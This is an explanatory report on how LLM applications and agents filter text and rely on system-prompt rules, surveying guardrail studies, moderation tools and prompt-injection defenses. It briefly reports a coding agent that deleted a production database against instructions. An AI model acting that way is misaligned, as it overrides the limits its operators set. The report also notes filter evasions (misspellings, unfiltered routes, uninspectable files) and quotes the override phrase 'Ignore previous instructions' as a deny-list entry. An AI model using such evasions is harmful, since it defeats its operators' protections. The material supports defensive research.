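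Nine of the 30 agents had no documented guardrails. Eight limited the permissions or actions of their tools, and seven had documented defenses against prompt injection. Nine, mostly command-line and browser agents, had a documented sandbox or virtual machine.

Seven of the thirteen business platforms describe guardrails that customers can set up, but no sandboxing or containment. In HubSpot's Breeze, the person who builds an agent decides whether its actions need approval. Approval is the default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. The same product can therefore produce both guarded and unguarded agents, and its index entry can't show how many customers chose each.

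A company with good but poorly documented protections would look the same in this data as a company with no protections. The annotators wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something was absent. Across the eight safety fields for all 30 agents, 135 of the 240 entries had no public information. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 requests drew substantive comments.

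Documentation can also make products look safer than they are. A vendor can describe a filter without saying how often it fails, and the annotators ran no experiments to find out. Only three of the agents had documented third-party testing.

### Why the figures cannot be pooled

Sandboxing appears in 70% of the open-source projects that run privileged commands and in 30% of the agents in the index, but this gap doesn't show that open-source agents are better protected. The first figure comes from repositories and leaves out projects that can't run such commands, while the second comes from documentation and covers every indexed agent. A vendor that runs its agent on its own servers may isolate it without documenting it.

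| | Dai and colleagues | Gomez-Rangel and colleagues | Staufer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 157 open-source agents with at least 100 stars | 89 open-source applications with over 1,000 stars | 30 prominent agents, 23 of them closed source |
| Main evidence | Code, configuration, tests and documentation | Documentation, configuration and code | Documentation, websites and demos |
| Date | May 2026 | 2025 | End of 2025 |
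| Protection counted | Controls on an agent's actions | Logins and user permissions | Any documented guardrail |
| Usual denominator | Projects with the relevant capability | All applications | All agents |

Adding the samples together would not give a meaningful share of unguarded applications. Eleven projects run privileged commands without a visible approval or authorization control, twenty applications have no access control, and nine agents have no documented guardrails, which makes 40 out of 276, or 14%. But that total would include a harmless program on someone's laptop and a commercial agent whose maker published little about it, and neither should be counted as unguarded without further evidence.

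The samples also overlap. Codex, Gemini CLI and Browser Use are in both the 157-project study and the index, so a pooled total would count them twice. Removing the duplicates wouldn't fix the difference in what the studies measured.

Even studies of the same repositories can disagree if their reviewers read different files. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 30 Python agent repositories on 40 capabilities, such as whether consequential actions wait for a person's approval. Fixed rules then turned the ratings into a level from zero to seven. Each model received a selection of files limited to 90,000 characters. At the median, the models received 11 files per repository, while the agent's folder held about 134.

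When a fresh panel of judges read the same selected files, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. In another comparison, where the selected files also changed for most repositories, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. For nine repositories, the researchers put files with guard-related names first in the selection, and this changed 23 of 54 safety ratings. Twelve of the 30 repositories had no definite level because the judges hadn't seen the necessary files.

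These results come from a new, uncalibrated method. Human reviewers with access to a whole repository should miss less, but they still have to choose which files to open. When researchers count repositories, "no guardrail found" is more informative if they report how much of the code they read.

### The missing count of moderation checks

A search of research papers found no study that counts keyword lists, guard models or calls to moderation endpoints across LLM applications. Naik and colleagues cite two larger studies of agent projects, one of 439 applications and one that sampled from 73,014 projects built on ten frameworks. They say both checked for testing or engineering practices. Their own list of 40 capabilities includes checking whether an agent's output is safe for its destination, but this covers code and actions as well as text.

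Dependency data from package registries could show how many public projects list a particular guardrail library, but it would miss most other ways to moderate text. For example, OpenAI's general-purpose library contains both a chat function and a moderation function, so a project that depends on it may use only the chat function. Dependency data also leaves out keyword lists that developers write themselves.

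Searching for actual function calls would work better, and researchers have already done this on a large scale for other purposes. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) describes a search of public GitHub repositories with at least five stars for functions from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The researchers used static analysis to confirm that the programs called these functions, discarded repositories that only imported them, and removed forks, which left 28,065 repositories. A moderation study could use the same steps with a list of moderation functions.

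A code search for guardrails would need a fairly long list of tools to look for. *Bridging the Safety Gap* (2025) names OpenAI's moderation service, the Perspective API, the guard model Llama Guard, and the toolkits Guardrails and NeMo Guardrails, and these are only some of the options. Guard models are awkward to detect because a program can load them with the same functions as any other model. The search would need to check the model's name, which may be in a settings file.

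A list of calls to moderation services would show how many repositories make them, but not what share of LLM applications do. If 2,000 repositories called a moderation service, they could be most of the LLM applications that accept messages from strangers or a tiny fraction of them. To estimate the share, the study would need a separate sample of applications, chosen without regard to whether they moderate anything.

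A count of applications with visible guardrails would have to include small projects, which common filters tend to remove. *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (2026), which counts the use of software for running models, excludes repositories with one contributor or fewer than 100 commits. This filter is sensible for finding mature projects, but it would drop many chatbots that one person wrote and put online. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) instead sampled at four levels of popularity, starting from zero stars, and found configuration files for AI agents in 846 of 10,008 repositories (8.5%). However, every repository in the sample had to contain at least one configuration file of a type that the study tracked, so the 8.5% doesn't describe GitHub as a whole.

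The researchers would also need to record who can send messages to each application, because a missing filter matters more in a public chatbot than in a private writing tool. For each check they find, they should note whether it covers inputs, outputs or both, and whether it is on by default. Otherwise, they would count LibreChat's optional moderation the same as a filter that always runs.

A random sample of 400 applications, read by hand, would estimate a rate near 50% to within about five percentage points. If only 2% had a moderation check, the sample would contain about eight such applications, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 1% to 4%. That would be enough to show that moderation is rare, but eight applications would be too few to compare keyword lists with guard models.

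An automated detector could cover far more projects, but if checks are rare, most of its flags could be wrong. The detector in the earlier example finds 60% of real checks and wrongly flags 5% of the other projects. If 2% of projects had checks, it would correctly flag 12 projects in every 1,000 and wrongly flag 49, so reviewers would have to confirm every flag by hand.

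## How do applications filter text with keyword lists, guard models and provider APIs?

Keyword lists, guard models and moderation endpoints differ in what they recognize, how long they take and who gets to see the text.

### Keyword lists

A keyword filter searches text for the entries on a list. Dify, an open-source platform on which people assemble LLM applications from ready-made parts, includes a simple one. According to Dify's *Moderation Tool*, a builder can enter "confidential" as a keyword, and any message that contains it then gets a preset reply instead of an answer from the model. Stripped down, such a filter looks like this:

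```
BLOCKED = ["kill", "bomb"]

text = message.lower()
if any(word in text for word in BLOCKED):
    show("Sorry, I can't help with that.")
else:
    send_to_model(message)
```

Converting the message to lower case is a form of normalization, which turns different spellings of a word into one form before the search. It lets the filter catch "KILL", but not "k1ll" or "k i l l". Developers can add steps that turn digits into letters or remove spaces, but these steps also create new false matches. For example, "pick illustrations" contains "kill" once the space is removed.

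QuantumNous' new-api, a gateway that relays requests to model providers, has a short word filter in *service/sensitive.go*. In a copy from version 0.9.25 or later, the code goes through the messages in a request, skips images and empty text, converts the rest to lower case and searches for all the listed words at once. A match produces an error. Because the function skips images, it doesn't catch banned words inside them, and a comment marks image checking as unfinished.

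This code has no visible test for word boundaries, so it appears to match a keyword anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word. ByteChef, an automation platform, matches whole words instead. A keyword matches only if no letter, digit or underscore comes directly before or after it, so "cat" matches "cat!" but not "cats" or "category".

An older edition of Dify's *Moderation Tool* used "kill" as its sample keyword. With that keyword, both kinds of matching would block a message from someone who would kill for a cup of coffee, which OpenAI's *How to use the moderation API* gives as an example of a harmless request.

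| Message | Substring search for "kill" | Whole-word search for "kill" |
|---|---|---|
| "I would kill for a coffee." | False match | False match |
| "Which skills should I list on my résumé?" | False match | Correctly passes |
| "What's the best way of killing my neighbor?" | Correctly blocks | Misses |
| "How do I k1ll my neighbor?" | Misses | Misses |

Whole-word matching also depends on the language. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, and a rule like ByteChef's counts Chinese characters as letters. A keyword in the middle of a sentence would almost always be next to another character, so the filter would miss it. Developers need a substring search or a program that first splits Chinese sentences into words.

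Regular expressions match text by its form instead of by fixed words. LibreChat's filters use them mainly to catch secrets. Its *Content Filter Object Structure* includes the pattern `ORG-[A-Z0-9]{12}`, which matches "ORG-" followed by twelve capital letters or digits. Patterns work well for access keys and account numbers because these, unlike threats and insults, have a fixed format. LibreChat accepts only patterns that it can check in time proportional to the length of the text. Some other patterns can take so long to check on a specially written message that they freeze the server.

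After a match, LibreChat can block the message, redact the matching text, or record the match and leave the message unchanged. Recording is a sensible first step because it shows operators how many ordinary messages a new pattern would have blocked. Redaction is harder to get right. The replacement function in new-api searches the text character by character but cuts it by byte position, and a Chinese character usually takes three bytes. The search appears to return character positions. If it does, the function puts the replacement in the wrong place whenever Chinese text comes before the match.

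A filter's position in the code also matters. dustinhealy (2026) added the first version of LibreChat's secrets filter in a pull request, a proposed change that other developers review. The filter runs before OpenAI's moderation check, so that a password or key it catches doesn't go to OpenAI. At first it covered only the chat page's route, so anyone with an API key could have skipped it by using either of two other routes to the same agents. A later commit in the same pull request added the filter to both routes, and the maintainer merged the result on 10 June 2026.

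In another commit, dustinhealy changed the code to log and skip invalid patterns, because an administrator's typo could have made every chat request fail. Chat continues with the remaining patterns, but without the protection the mistyped one was meant to provide.

Flowise, another tool for assembling LLM applications, combines a list with a language model. The builder writes a deny list with entries such as "Ignore previous instructions". According to Flowise's *Simple Prompt Moderation*, a second LLM judges whether the user's message is close to an entry. If it is, the user sees an error message. This can catch paraphrases that a plain search would miss, but it adds a model call and makes the result less predictable.

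### A thousand keyword lists from Chinese projects

Keyword lists were common in Chinese software before LLM applications existed. For *The effect of information controls on developers in China*, Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and Ruan (2018) collected more than 1,000 of them from GitHub, an early use of repository mining to study moderation. Chinese law holds service providers responsible for what appears on their platforms, and the researchers wanted to know whether individual developers also build in censorship.

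They started with 21,934 keywords that earlier studies had extracted from chat and live-streaming apps. They combined these with twelve words that often appear near such lists, including "filter", "banned" and "sensitive". GitHub limited automated searches to ten requests per minute, so searching for every combination would have taken at least 18 days. They therefore searched for each keyword alone first and skipped its combinations if it returned few results.

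The searches from 26 June to 26 July 2016 produced 648,323 files. A program extracted 45,986 lists with at least 20 entries and at least one Chinese character. Many of these had nothing to do with censorship, since a list of Chinese cities would also qualify.

Knockel and colleagues tried two ways of identifying censorship lists. They first searched for the characters for "Falun", from the banned religious group Falun Gong. This found 915 candidates, of which 838 were censorship lists, and a manual search of the same files found 46 more. They also trained a classifier on 27 known lists, using counts of the words in each list. It flagged 1,391 lists, and the researchers confirmed 1,054 by hand, including 852 of the 884 they had already found and 202 new ones. The single search term therefore worked surprisingly well, although this method would work only for a subject with such a reliable marker.

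The 1,054 lists contained 215,007 different keywords. The median list had 1,026 entries and the longest had 38,237. The most common entries included sexual terms, Falun Gong, independence movements and the names of political leaders. The most frequent keyword appeared in 703 lists, but the lists otherwise had little in common, so two programs with a "sensitive words" filter could block very different messages.

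Knockel and colleagues could not explain where the lists came from. The lists seemed too long for one developer to write and too different to share a source. Some must have been copied, because only 524 of the 1,054 were unique, but copying doesn't explain the differences among those 524.

The study doesn't show how many Chinese projects filter text, because the researchers searched only for projects with lists. They suggested sampling Chinese projects whether or not the projects filter anything. They also didn't check whether any program used the lists it contained. The files alone don't show the developers' motives. Some may have feared liability, while others may have followed habit or agreed with the censorship.

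### Guard models

A guard model receives a policy and the text to judge, and returns a verdict. The policy can be a fixed list of harms or rules that the developers write themselves. For a shop's support chat, it could be: "Threats against staff are unsafe. Complaints, even rude ones, are safe." A keyword list can't express this distinction. In code, the check is another model call:

```
verdict = guard_model(POLICY, message)   # "safe" or "unsafe"
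if verdict == "safe": send_to_model(message)
else:                 show("Sorry, I can't help with that.")
```

Meta's Llama Guard takes a list of harm categories and labels text "safe" or "unsafe". OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy, reasons about it and returns a decision with an explanation. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) calls the general approach "policy-as-prompt". It is attractive because a team can change the rules by editing a sentence instead of retraining a model.

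The same paper warns that a written policy doesn't control a model reliably. The model may misread the policy, or the text it judges may contain instructions meant to change its verdict. Neumann and colleagues recommend measuring how changes to the policy's wording affect the model's decisions. They focus mainly on online communities, where members need to debate rules and appeal decisions, but a developer who edits the policy of a support chat should run this test too.

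A guard model can also check text differently depending on who wrote it. *AprielGuard* (2025) introduces an 8-billion-parameter guard model from the software company ServiceNow that checks the assistant's reply for harmful content and the user's message for attempts to manipulate the assistant. A question about a disturbing subject therefore doesn't trigger the harm check unless the reply is harmful. The paper criticizes moderation endpoints because they usually don't separate risks from users and risks from models. ServiceNow was presenting a competing product, but the distinction is useful.

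The guard models that ServiceNow compared vary a lot in size:

| Guard model | Parameters | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 86 million | Whether a prompt is an injection or jailbreak attempt |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Whether text is safe, controversial or unsafe, in up to 119 languages |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | Four kinds of harm: sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment |
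| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | The safety of text and images |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 or 120 billion | Whatever the developer's policy covers |

Operators can download these models and run them on their own machines, so users' messages stay there. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory for its parameters alone, while the 86-million-parameter model needs less than 0.2. But an application can also use a downloadable model through an outside service, which sends the text off the operator's machines. The sample code in *ModerationProcessor*, from the agent-building framework Mastra, calls gpt-oss-safeguard this way, through OpenRouter.

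Guard models also add delay, especially if a design needs several calls. According to *AprielGuard*, IBM's Granite Guardian checks for one category of harm per evaluation, so checking five categories takes five evaluations. Models that write out their reasoning before the verdict usually take longer because they generate more text.

Llama Prompt Guard 2 also has a length limit. It reads at most 512 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. ServiceNow's team worked around this by splitting long texts into overlapping pieces and using the highest score. With an overlap of 64 tokens, a 2,000-token message takes five pieces. Using the highest score catches an attack in any single piece, but it also gives long harmless texts more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each piece had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, five pieces would have about a 10% chance. Splitting can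 also hide an attack spread across distant passages, because the guard model doesn't see them together.

### Moderation endpoints

With a moderation endpoint, the provider chooses the categories and runs the classifier. OpenAI offers one free of charge that classifies text and images in 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. The result contains a score between 0 and 1 for each category, a true-or-false value for each category, and an overall value called `flagged`. The application can follow `flagged` or compare the scores with thresholds of its own:

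```
result = moderate(message)
highest = max(result.category_scores.values())
if highest > THRESHOLD: reject(message)
else:                   send_to_model(message)
```

Suppose three customers write to the shop's support chat and the endpoint returns these invented scores:

| Message | Highest score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill the alarm on this clock?" | violence, 0.06 | Allow | Allow |
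| "If my parcel isn't here tomorrow, I'll come and smash up your warehouse." | violence, 0.64 | Block | Allow |
| "Tell me where your driver lives so I can hurt him." | harassment/threatening, 0.91 | Block | Block |

The two thresholds give different results only for the second message. The 0.5 threshold blocks it, so a customer who is probably just angry gets no help, while the 0.8 threshold lets it through, so staff may never hear about a possible threat. The shop could send messages between 0.5 and 0.8 to an employee and block those above 0.8. It could also set a different threshold for each category, for example a low one for self-harm, with a reply that offers help. The shop would need to test the thresholds on real messages, because how often each one blocks harmless text or misses harmful text depends on the classifier.

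Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail toolkit rejects text if its highest score exceeds a threshold in the code or if OpenAI flags it, according to *OpenAI Moderation Guardrail Usage*. Raising the threshold therefore can't make the filter more lenient than OpenAI's decision. If OpenAI flagged the warehouse message, the toolkit would reject it even with a threshold of 0.8.

OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint and warns that custom thresholds may need recalibration. The sample code uses the model name `omni-moderation-latest`, which can stay the same through an upgrade, so a filter can start blocking different messages without any change in the repository.

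Scores also don't transfer between providers. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* lists categories such as "Toxic", "Derogatory", "Insult" and "Profanity", which don't correspond neatly to OpenAI's. A developer who switches providers has to choose new thresholds, and some kinds of content may lose or gain a category.

Seven of OpenAI's 13 categories, including hate and harassment, work only on text. If an application submits an image alone, the endpoint returns a score of 0 for these categories because it hasn't checked them, and the program could easily treat the image as harmless.

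OpenAI can also return moderation scores with a model's reply, which saves a separate request. The model generates its reply regardless of the scores, so the application has to check them before it displays the text. If a moderation step fails, the response contains an error instead of scores, and OpenAI's Python sample raises an exception. The scores cover the arguments and results of tool calls, but not the tools' names and descriptions.

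A good refusal can trigger a flag too, because it may mention the harmful request. An output filter that blocks every flagged reply might then replace a helpful answer, such as a crisis line's phone number, with a generic error message. This is one reason OpenAI advises against blocking text automatically based on its scores.

### Checking a reply while it appears

Most chat applications stream replies, showing the words as the model generates them. This makes output hard to check, because a complete check requires the full reply. OpenAI's combined moderation scores, for example, arrive only after the model has finished. An application can hold back the text until then and lose the benefit of streaming, or show it immediately and risk displaying something it would have blocked.

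A compromise is to check the reply in pieces. According to Dify's *Moderation API Extension*, last modified on 2 July 2026, Dify sends streamed output to the developer's moderation service in 100-character segments. Smaller segments allow an earlier decision but require more calls. At 100 characters per segment, a 3,000-character reply would take 30 calls.

A filter that checks each 100-character piece separately also misses any keyword that starts in one piece and ends in the next. The 12-letter word "confidential" would cross a boundary from 11 of the 100 possible starting positions, so the filter would miss about 11% of its occurrences. Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* describes using a sliding window instead. If each check includes the last 11 characters of the text before it, the filter finds the word wherever it starts. Finding a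 harmful meaning that develops over several paragraphs takes much more context.

If the check finds a problem after part of the reply has appeared, the application can withdraw the text. Alibaba Cloud shows how its web firewall can do this for Dify by sending a `message_replace` event. The user's program should then stop receiving the reply and replace the displayed text. This works only if the program handles the event, and the user may already have read or copied the text.

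*From Judgment to Interference*, by Li, Sheng and colleagues, presents a monitor that checks a reply while the model is generating it, so that the system can stop a harmful one early. A classifier trained only on complete replies may do worse on partial ones, because harmful and harmless answers can start the same way.

### How four projects filter text

Dify, Flowise, LibreChat and Apache APISIX are examples of how projects combine these choices, but they don't represent LLM applications in general. APISIX is a gateway that an operator can place between an application and a model provider, not an LLM application itself. The table describes the projects' documentation as of December 2026 unless it gives another date.

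| Project | Methods | What it checks | Default | Streamed replies | Errors and unreadable content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dify (July 2026) | Keywords, OpenAI's endpoint, the developer's own service | Input, output or both | Off until the builder adds it | 100-character segments for the developer's own service | Moderation guides don't cover service failures |
| Flowise | Deny list with an LLM judge, OpenAI's endpoint | Input | Off until the builder adds it | Not checked | Moderation guides don't cover service failures |
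| LibreChat (v0.8.9, November 2026; OpenAI option as of March 2025) | Regular expressions, OpenAI's endpoint | Messages, and for regular expressions also files, prompts and other stored text | Off | Model output is exempt from the regular expressions | Files that the filter can't inspect pass by default |
| Apache APISIX | Alibaba Cloud's moderation service | Input, optionally output | Once the operator adds the plugin, input checks are on and output checks are off | At the end by default, or in batches | Requests that the plugin can't inspect pass by default |

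In all four, someone has to add or enable the filter. In Dify and Flowise, the builder of each application does this, so two applications on the same server can have different protection. In LibreChat, the operator controls the newer filters from a single configuration file, and settings for individual users or groups can't change them. Releasebot's *LibreChat Release Notes* date version 0.8.9 to 17 November 2026.

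Input checks are easier to find than output checks. According to Flowise's *OpenAI Moderation*, developers can choose the error message for content that OpenAI's endpoint identifies as harmful. Flowise's deny list checks only what the user writes. Drupal's moderation guardrail also checks only input, and developers can apply it to selected uses instead of every request. Input-only filtering saves time and avoids the problem of checking output as it streams, but it can't catch a harmful answer to a harmless question.

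APISIX supports output checks but leaves them off by default. When an operator turns them on, APISIX checks streamed replies at the final packet by default, when the user has normally seen most of the text. An earlier edition of Apache APISIX's *ai aliyun content moderation* also describes a real-time mode that checks batches of up to 128 characters by default. To stop harmful text from appearing in streamed replies, an operator would therefore have to turn on output checks and switch to real-time mode.

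LibreChat uses regular expressions for a narrower purpose than general moderation. Its built-in patterns look for access keys, and operators can add others, such as patterns for phone numbers. LibreChat redacts matches only in new, text-only messages in agent chats, and blocks other content that matches. By default, it allows files it can't inspect, which keeps older files usable but means someone can get a secret past the filter by putting it in such a file.

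LibreChat's *Automated Moderation System (optional)* page mostly describes limits on logins, registrations and message rates, which protect the server from abuse. Only the OpenAI option on that page checks what users write, so a project's terminology can mislead a researcher searching for moderation code. Users collect points for violations, and in the example settings LibreChat bans them for two hours each time their score reaches another multiple of 20. A message violation earns one point, while a request from something other than a browser earns 20, enough for an immediate ban.

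The guides explain settings more fully than errors, so finding out what an application does when a moderation call fails usually requires reading the code. OpenAI's status page has recorded a moderation incident with errors and timeouts. The *OpenAI Moderation* guide for LiteLLM, a widely used proxy for model providers, tells operators to monitor their usage because the endpoint has rate limits. An application could therefore lose its moderation check when it has the most users.

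A configuration error can also remove filters. By default, LibreChat does not start if its main configuration file is invalid. An operator can override this so that the server starts with default settings instead. The regular-expression filters are off by default, so a typo elsewhere in the file could then switch all of them off. LibreChat logs a warning and advises against using the override in production.

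Dify provides a template for developers who want to write their own moderation rules. The template has separate switches and preset replies for input and output, but the function that decides whether text breaks the rules always returns `False`. Developers are supposed to replace this function. Until they do, the moderation step never blocks a message, even when it is switched on.

### What toolkits add

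Guardrail toolkits let developers add these checks with a few lines of configuration. In NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit, developers list the checks, called rails, that should run on input and output. According to NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, the rail `openai moderation` relies on OpenAI's `flagged` value, while `openai moderation detailed` applies custom logic to individual categories. Developers can switch between the two by changing one line, but the rails may block different messages.

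Guardrails AI and LLM Guard offer ready-made checks, called validators and scanners respectively. A developer can combine several, such as checks for personal data and toxic language, without writing a separate integration for each. Mastra's moderation processor puts the model, categories, threshold and action in one block of settings. Its sample sets the threshold to 0.7 and the action to block.

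Developers still have to choose the settings carefully. The moderation check in OpenAI's Guardrails library covers all categories unless the developer limits it to specific ones. The sample configuration in OpenAI's *Moderation* lists only hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content, so a developer who copies it unchanged won't be checking for harassment.

Toolkits also change what researchers need to search for. A NeMo Guardrails project can use OpenAI's moderation endpoint without calling it in its own code, because the toolkit makes the call. The only sign may be the line `- openai moderation` in a configuration file. A search for API calls would miss this line, and a search for the toolkit's name would find the project but not show which checks it uses.

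## How much safety is left to instructions in the prompt?

Keyword lists and moderation endpoints give the program a verdict that it can act on, whatever the model would have replied. A prompt-only rule gives the program no such verdict, but it is the easiest guardrail to build. For the shop's support chat, it could look like this:

```
RULES = "Discuss only orders and deliveries. Never give out a driver's address."

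reply = model(system=RULES, user=message)
show(reply)
```

Nothing between the last two lines checks the reply against the rules. If the model gives out an address, the customer sees it.

### How an instruction works as a guardrail

Providers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's message. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to prioritize instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool. A model trained this way should refuse a user request that breaks a safety policy in the system prompt.

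This ranking resembles the privileges in an operating system, where an ordinary user can't delete an administrator's files. But an operating system enforces privileges in code, while a model learns the ranking from training examples. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model can therefore get the ranking wrong, either by accident or because an attacker manipulates it.

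In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) calls enforcing rules through prompt instructions "Pretty Please policy enforcement". Developers can try to enforce any rule this way just by writing it down, which is probably why the approach is popular. In one of Baracaldo's examples, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Access controls outside the model could have prevented this, for example if the agent's database account had no permission to delete.

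Code can't enforce some rules, such as a ban on flattering the user too much, and Baracaldo accepts that an imperfect method is the best available for those. The avoidable risk comes from rules that developers leave to the prompt even though code could enforce them. In the agents that Weng and colleagues studied, 67% of the constraints at the prompt stage are only requests to the model.

### What 407 system prompts contain

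*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) is the largest study of what system prompts contain. It combines four public collections of prompts, for a total of 407 files from 62 vendors, including 155 prompts for chat assistants and 108 for coding agents. Some files are near-duplicates, so the researchers estimate that 370 documents are distinct.

A program split each prompt into paragraph-like blocks and assigned each block to one of eight categories by its wording. The researchers tested these assignments by checking six blocks from each category.

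| Category | Share of classified words | Correct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and protocols | 58.0% | 4 of 6 |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% | 4 of 6 |
| Other | 11.7% | 2 of 6 |
| Memory and context | 7.4% | 5 of 6 |
| Safety policy | 5.4% | 4 of 6 |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% | 5 of 6 |
| Legal and intellectual property | 2.1% | 6 of 6 |
| Explicit boundaries against injected instructions | 0.2% | 5 of 6 |

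The emphatic rules show a similar pattern. Of 4,725 lines with words such as "NEVER", "CRITICAL" or "REQUIRED", 639 concern tool protocol, 478 concern file editing and code safety, and only 56 concern harmful content. However, the study's nine categories cover at most 2,434 lines, so about half of the lines fall outside them. Some of those could be safety rules worded in ways the search didn't recognize.

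"Safety" also has a narrow meaning in these counts. A rule like "NEVER delete a file without asking" would probably count as file safety or tool protocol rather than "safety", although it may be the most important safety rule in a coding agent's prompt. Because each block gets only one category, a safety rule in the middle of a long paragraph about tools adds nothing to the safety share.

The classifier was right on 35 of the 48 test blocks, or 73%, with every category weighted equally. Weighting categories by their share of words lowers this to about 65%, because the classifier did worse than average on the large tools category. The test was also automated and used keywords instead of independent human labels. It's reasonable to conclude that text about tools far outweighs text about safety policy, but the 5.4% could easily be off by several points.

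The sample has problems too. All but 31 of the 407 files are leaked or reconstructed, and Patsakis and colleagues can't confirm that they are complete or accurate. Many come from closed products. Anthropic and OpenAI account for 210 of the files, so the percentages depend heavily on those two companies. Some of the other prompts share text. For example, 54% of the five-word sequences in the prompt of RooCode, an open-source coding agent built from a copy of Cline, also appear in Cline's prompt.

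Open-source applications would be easier to study this way, because researchers can read the prompts in the repository and trace which ones the program sends.

### Few prompts address planted instructions

Patsakis and colleagues also searched for five defenses against prompt injection and similar attacks. A prompt can tell the model to keep the prompt secret, to rank some instructions above others, to treat marked text only as data, to ignore instructions inside documents, or to refuse jailbreak attempts. They limited this search to 95 files, the longest prompt of each type from each vendor.

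Of the 62 vendors, 35 have at least one of these defenses, but 20 of the 35 only tell the model to keep the prompt secret. Secrecy may make an attack slightly harder to design, but it doesn't stop the agent from following instructions on a web page to forward the user's mail. Telling the model to keep the prompt secret also often fails, as the existence of these collections shows. The other 15 vendors, about a quarter of the total, have at least one of the other four defenses. Seven vendors, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, combine three or more defenses.

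These numbers may be too low, because the search could miss unusual wording or a defense in a shorter prompt from the same vendor. They also leave out defenses outside the prompt, such as training and classifiers.

### Published and leaked Claude prompts

Anthropic publishes current and past system prompts for its consumer apps, but not for Claude Code or Cowork (Willison, 2026). This let Patsakis and colleagues compare published and leaked prompts for five Claude models. The word counts in the last two rows are estimates based on the average lengths and shares.

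| | Published prompts | Leaked prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 3,080 words | 20,215 words |
| Safety policy | 34.5% (about 1,060 words) | 8.9% (about 1,800 words) |
| Tools and protocols | 17.1% (about 530 words) | 57.2% (about 11,600 words) |

Safety text makes up almost four times as large a share of the published prompts as of the leaked ones, but the leaked prompts contain more safety text in total. The share is lower because the leaked prompts add thousands of words about tools. Someone who reads only the published prompts would therefore overestimate what share of the full text concerns safety. The lower percentage in the leaked prompts could also be mistaken for evidence that the product has fewer safety instructions than Anthropic publishes.

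For four of the five models, the leaked file contains 76% to 94% of the published text word for word, which suggests that these leaks are largely genuine. For the fifth, Sonnet 4.6, the figure is only 38%. Text that appears only in the leaked files can't be checked this way, and the comparison covers only one company.

### What the model does without being told

A model may refuse harmful requests without any instruction, so a short safety section doesn't mean the developers care little about safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much difference a prompt can make. Anthropic tested the model through its API without a system prompt, and then with a nearly final version of the prompt for its chat app, claude.ai. Both tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in production.

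| Test | No system prompt | With the claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to single harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Appropriate behavior throughout child-safety conversations | 84% | 100% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0% | 0.34% |

The model handled most harmful requests safely without being told to. Adding the prompt cut failures on single requests from 5.33% to 0.47%, but the model also refused a few more harmless requests. Some of the failures were mild, because Anthropic grades this test strictly and counts as failures replies that discourage drug use but include too much practical detail.

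An open-source application that calls Claude through the API doesn't get the claude.ai prompt. It starts with what is in the middle column, plus any safeguards Anthropic applies to API traffic. Anthropic encourages API developers to add their own safety instructions, and a repository shows whether they did.

Companies also move protections between the prompt and the model. In June 2026, Anthropic largely dealt with problems in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled self-harm and child safety by updating the claude.ai prompt. It planned to address them in training later. Applications with their own prompts would have had to make a similar change themselves.

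OpenAI, by contrast, moved protection against a different risk from the prompt into training. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), earlier models relied on extra cautionary prompts to avoid overwriting users' data, but OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without them. The largest GPT-5.6 model scored 0.83 on avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. Researchers who counted safety words would interpret the removal of the prompts as a loss of protection, although the behavior got only slightly worse.

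### Do models follow the instructions?

In early 2025, models struggled to follow more than a few rules at once. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a text adventure game and added 1 to 20 rules telling the model to output certain text under certain conditions. As the number of rules rose to 20, the pass rates of all five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, approached zero, even though the test contained no attacks or conflicting requests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better overall, but their advantage was smaller in tests where the user's request conflicted with the rules.

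Real prompts from two public collections of custom assistants contained 5.1 rules on average. The count includes every rule that a response can clearly follow or break, such as answering only in English, so it isn't limited to safety rules.

Newer models can follow more rules, but not an unlimited number. *Prompt Design at Scale*, from July 2026, tested five models on short essays with 10 to 160 rules about things like length and forbidden words. By 80 rules, none of the models produced a reply that followed all of them. Even a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in only about 2% of replies. Models may therefore still follow most of the rules in a long prompt, but a developer can't expect every rule to hold every time.

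A safety rule matters most when a user asks for something it forbids. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on user requests that conflict with the system prompt. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of these conflicts. They succeeded 96.6% of the time when there was no conflict.

Compliance varied widely by rule. Models kept to limits on topics and opinions in 93.8% of conflicts and obeyed a ban on one named tool in 89.5%, but they obeyed a ban on all tool calls in only 53.2%. A developer who wants a total ban can simply give the model no tools, which is far more reliable.

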